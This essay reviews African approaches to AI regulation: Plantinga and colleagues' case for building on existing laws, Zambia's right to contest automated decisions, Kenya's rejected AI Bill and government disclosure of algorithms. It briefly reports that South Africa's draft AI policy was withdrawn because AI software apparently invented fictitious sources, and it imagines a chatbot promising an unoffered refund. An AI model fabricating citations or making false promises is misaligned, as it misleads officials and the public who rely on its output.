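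*Navigating the Dilemmas of Digital Public Participation in Rural Areas*, a study of 312 residents and three officials in Greater Tzaneen, attributes the failures of early e-participation more to social, institutional and administrative barriers than to technology. This fits the ePPMOSA researchers' emphasis on officials and politics. The study's main recommendation is still free internet in places such as community halls, because residents with no data cannot comment online however responsive officials are. The study relied partly on online surveys, which may have missed some of the people with the worst internet access.

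The closest evidence to a pilot result comes from the City of Mbombela, in Mpumalanga province, where Thulare and Maremi (2026) worked with the municipality and the provincial government for two years. They found that participation still relied heavily on traditional methods and that digital platforms were used mainly to share information. The researchers are from the CSIR, an ePPMOSA partner, so their findings are not fully independent. It is also unclear whether their pilot was part of ePPMOSA.

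An earlier case study, *Operational Readiness for e-Governance in Local Government* by Thulare and Maremi, recommended a dedicated digital governance unit for Mbombela, along with better broadband and regular staff training. This approach is more centralised than letting participation officials assemble their own tools, but a municipality could do both. Officials could try cheap tools in one ward, and the unit could take over the ones residents use.

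## Do African countries need new AI laws, or should they build on the ones they have?

In *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa* (2024), Plantinga and colleagues recommend that countries start with the laws they already have when regulating AI. Municipal officials took a similar approach in the ePPMOSA pilots, starting with tools they already had.

### The warning against AI exceptionalism

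AI exceptionalism is the view that AI differs so much from earlier technology that it needs its own laws and institutions. Plantinga and colleagues worry that governments that take this view will overlook officials who have dealt with data, algorithms and automation for years. Suppose a bank's software refuses somebody a loan. The central bank, the data protection authority and the consumer protection office may all have a say already. Adding an AI commissioner would make it harder for the customer to work out where to complain. The researchers also expect separate AI laws and institutions to give a small elite control over policy and make officials more dependent on consultants.

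They also object to how some strategies describe AI. Mauritius's strategy describes software that can "learn, reason and decide at levels similar to that of a human". Egypt's lists staffing projections among the tasks in which "AI decides, human implements". But a staffing projection is only a forecast, and a manager still chooses whether to act on it. The researchers think such language can make local officials feel they have less control over AI than they do, which seems right.

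They admit that it is hard to say how much special treatment AI deserves. They conclude that governments should first invest in core data and digital governance, including skills and infrastructure, and then consider whether and when they need dedicated AI laws. The paper gives no test for when the core is good enough, so a government that wanted no AI law could keep postponing the decision.

### Twelve countries and a UNESCO checklist

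The researchers organised their search using the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, a voluntary framework that all 193 member states adopted in November 2021. It sets out broad values, then principles, then actions for governments, such as assessing the ethical impact of AI in public bodies and setting up a national commission on AI ethics. Under the Recommendation, a person or an organisation must always be responsible, never the software.

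The Recommendation is a slightly odd guide for a paper about existing law, because it rarely mentions any apart from data protection and human rights law. The researchers used it mainly as a checklist of topics. They searched government websites and legal databases for national laws, policies and strategies, mostly from 2018 to 2023. They covered Botswana, Kenya, Malawi, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Rwanda, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and added Benin and Egypt to include West and North Africa.

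Plantinga co-wrote the 2022 UNESCO landscape study of Southern Africa, which looked at how existing law applies to AI and how people were using AI. The 2024 paper covers more of the continent but relies on official documents.

### What existing rules can already do

Electronic transactions laws gave emails, digital documents and electronic signatures legal force. Their drafters had to settle who is responsible when one side of a deal is a machine. Under Botswana's 2014 Act, a person can make a contract with an automated system. A message from that system counts as coming from whoever had it programmed, unless somebody proves that it did not carry out its programming properly.

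Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the airline does not offer. On a plain reading, the airline is responsible for the promise, because the chatbot gave a bad answer but did not malfunction. The airline's lawyer might reply that nobody programmed that answer. A court would then have to decide whether training a model counts as programming it, a question legislators in 2014 had little reason to consider.

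Many African banks now practise model risk management. They use models to estimate, for instance, how many borrowers will default, and they usually keep a list of these models, have someone other than the builder test each one, and check whether the predictions prove accurate. Public bodies could do the same with their risk scores, but banks have specialists and strict regulators, and few municipalities have either.

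Environmental impact assessments show how outsiders can question a model. South African rules require openness about the method behind a prediction and let affected people object. A separate code for air pollution lists approved models and requires enough information for the authority to make a proper decision. Older models can also be unfair. Researchers in French-speaking Africa have found biases in two popular assessment tools, the Leopold matrix and the Fecteau grid.

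South Africa also has the Batho Pele ("people first") principles, from a 1997 White Paper on public services, which call on officials to give people better information, be more open and correct mistakes. The country's stricter administrative justice law requires administrative action to be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair, and lets people demand written reasons when an action harms their rights. If the mother with the Christmas overtime lived in South Africa, she could ask why the office refused her grant, whether or not software was involved. An agency that could tell her only that the computer scored her 0.74 could be in legal trouble even without an AI law.

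### A risk score under Zambia's data law

Zambia's Data Protection Act looks like strong protection against bad software. A decision based solely on automated processing of personal data may not have legal or similar effects on someone. The organisation must also let that person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. How much this helps the mother would depend on how the office set up its system:

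- If the software rejects every application that scores above 0.7, no official takes part, and she can demand that one look at her case.
- If the software shows the clerk a score and the clerk clicks "refuse", the decision is not solely automated, at least formally. She may have no right under this provision, even if clerks refuse almost everyone with a high score.
- If the agency uses anonymous district statistics to decide which offices to close, the provision does not apply because the software processes no personal data. She may still lose a day's pay travelling to the next town.

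This right is weakest against the advisory systems that Plantinga reviewed in 2022. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as in Zambia, Ethiopia's 2024 data law limits the right to contest a decision to solely automated ones, although it does require employers to tell staff about automated decisions and profiling.

A Zambian court could interpret "solely" loosely. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which treated a credit score as an automated decision where lenders relied on it heavily. That ruling does not bind Zambia, and companies have reasons to prefer the strict reading. South Africa's credit bureaus say in their approved code of conduct that they do not provide even the basis for a decision on credit. The banks' code, however, acknowledges automated decision-making.

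Zambia's parliament could close most of this gap without an AI Act by amending the existing Act to cover decisions that rely substantially on automated processing. That would help the mother, but not the people whose district office closed.

### Doubts about sandboxes and partnerships

Many African strategies propose regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under supervision before general rules apply to it. Some regulators, including Malawi's central bank, already use them for financial technology. Plantinga and colleagues accept that regulators can learn about a product this way, but they doubt that a small trial reveals much about what happens once everyone uses it. Regulators and companies also work closely together in sandboxes, often out of public view. The researchers want more people involved and clear rules on disclosure.

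They have similar worries about public-private partnerships. A company shares the cost of a government project and often supplies its own technology under a confidential contract. It may then be hard for the government to change supplier, and the regulator may come to share the company's point of view. GovChat's contracts and its dependence on WhatsApp show how complicated such arrangements can become.

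Digital Malawi, a project financed by the World Bank, is one of the paper's better examples. It is subject to Malawi's partnership and procurement laws and the bank's rules, publishes updates on bids and awards, and gives the public a way to complain. An AI project could use all of the same arrangements.

### How far the review supports its conclusion

The researchers left out court rulings, internal departmental policies and evidence of whether anyone implements the laws. This is a serious gap in a paper about existing "capabilities", because Zambia's right to human intervention, for example, is a capability only if people use it and somebody responds. They mention that access-to-information laws are hard to enforce, and that it is unclear whether Rwanda carried out any of its four-year-old recommendations on protecting children online. It would be useful to count how many people in each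 country have contested an automated decision, and to record what resulted.

They also left out health, where a wrong prediction can kill someone. They acknowledge that the sample leans towards English-speaking countries in the south and east. Benin is the only country in it from French-speaking West and Central Africa, where the legal systems are often quite different.

In an article republished by Stuff, two technology law scholars at Leeds and Strathmore universities write that many African countries passed data protection laws and then did not set up a regulator, or set one up without enough money. They therefore warn against passing AI laws that nobody will enforce. The same problem weakens the case for building on existing laws, since a regulator with no staff cannot take on AI either. Plantinga and colleagues' partial answer is to use whichever institution works. They note that in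 some countries the competition authority may be better placed to deal with privacy than the data protection authority, because it has more resources.

### The case for a dedicated AI law

Rights like Zambia's help one person at a time, after the decision, and only if that person knows that software was involved. In the invented grants office, the software flagged 650 eligible people. Each person the office refused would see only their own refusal and could not tell that the threshold was the problem. Somebody has to test the system before the office uses it and then review the results for everyone. They also need the legal power to demand records from any department or supplier. A data protection authority may lack this power where there is no personal data, and a central bank has no role in a grants office.

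This is a good argument for new legal duties, and I find no convincing reply to it in the 2024 paper. It is a weaker argument for a new regulator, because a legislature could give the job to an auditor-general or an existing data protection authority.

The scholars writing in Stuff do want AI legislation, but they object to copying Europe. The EU bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others based on their risk, and the draft laws in Kenya and Ethiopia follow that approach. The scholars think it suits countries with well-funded regulators and people who know their rights. Until African governments have something better, they would consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in areas such as healthcare. But a moratorium would also need enforcement, and it might stop useful work. The scholars mention AI screening for tuberculosis and cervical cancer in Ethiopia and Rwanda, which could save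 lives if it finds cases that doctors would miss.

### What governments have tried since

Plantinga does not appear to have commented publicly on the African Union's AI strategy, the Kenyan or Ethiopian bills, South Africa's withdrawn draft or the 2026 Global Index. The criticisms below come from other people.

In its July 2024 strategy, the African Union promises an "Africa-centric, development-oriented and inclusive approach". Ugwumba, in *Why ‘Development’ Is the Wrong Regulatory Concept for African AI Governance*, argues that "development" is too vague to regulate anything. The African Union asks foreign partners to speed up the use of AI but also warns that foreign AI may undermine sovereignty, and it can justify both as development. Ugwumba would prefer targets specific enough to show whether a government has met them, such as the same minimum pay for outsourced AI workers as for people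 in similar local jobs.

Nigeria's example is more worrying. According to Ugwumba, its 2025 strategy drew on a report by Google, which sells cloud services, that recommended "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", and the strategy was developed at a workshop that Google, Meta and Microsoft helped create. This is close to what Plantinga and colleagues feared from partnerships, except that here the companies helped shape the policy itself.

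Kenya went furthest towards a dedicated law. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill aimed to fill gaps in existing laws, including the Data Protection Act (Nyarangi, 2026, *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*). It proposed an AI Commissioner to register and audit systems and investigate complaints, an AI Authority to set standards and run sandboxes, and an advisory committee. Fines could reach 5 million shillings or a percentage of turnover, and some offences, including harmful deepfakes, could bring up to two years in prison.

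The Commissioner would need a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years of managing public and private institutions, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). Few people can meet all these requirements, and Kenya's data protection office would probably need some of the same staff. The Bill illustrates the duplication that worries Plantinga and colleagues.

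A Kenyan Senate committee rejected the Bill in October 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*), though its recommendation is not a vote of the full Senate. The committee thought the penalties and compliance duties would drive small local developers out of the market. It also wants AI legislation to wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Like the 2024 paper, the committee would leave a dedicated law until later, but it wants an AI policy first, while Plantinga and colleagues would start with ordinary data and digital governance.

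South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. Sixteen days later, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced its withdrawal because the reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). AI software had apparently invented the sources, and an ordinary reference check would have caught them. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 12 June.

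Van Rooyen (2026) reports in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027, months later than promised, and that public comment will follow only after that. In November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that MPs are now weighing a dedicated AI Act. In the meantime, anyone harmed by a public body's use of software will have to rely on administrative justice and data protection law, which is a practical reason to make those laws work whatever Parliament decides.

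### Governments' own use of AI

In the 2026 Global Index, which covers 135 countries with data up to September 2025, Adams and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of countries require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems, and only 26 per cent have rules for buying AI fairly and accountably. They list 13 countries in the Global South with any framework or initiative on disclosure, and none is African. They also found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries, including Ghana, Kenya and Uganda, had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks.

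The index may undercount the kind of law that interests Plantinga. In at least one area, its researchers accepted general laws only with evidence that somebody had applied them to AI. South Africa is not among the 13, though it has had an access-to-information law since 2000. But such a general law is a poor substitute for a public list of systems, because people can hardly ask for records about a system they have never heard of.

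Canada shows how a government could fill this gap without an AI Act or a new regulator. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated systems used in decisions about individuals, and to publish information about those systems. That wording seems to cover a score that only advises a clerk. An African government could probably issue similar instructions under its existing powers, but it would have to check that departments followed them. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 45 per cent of the cases where countries in the Global South had a framework for responsible AI.
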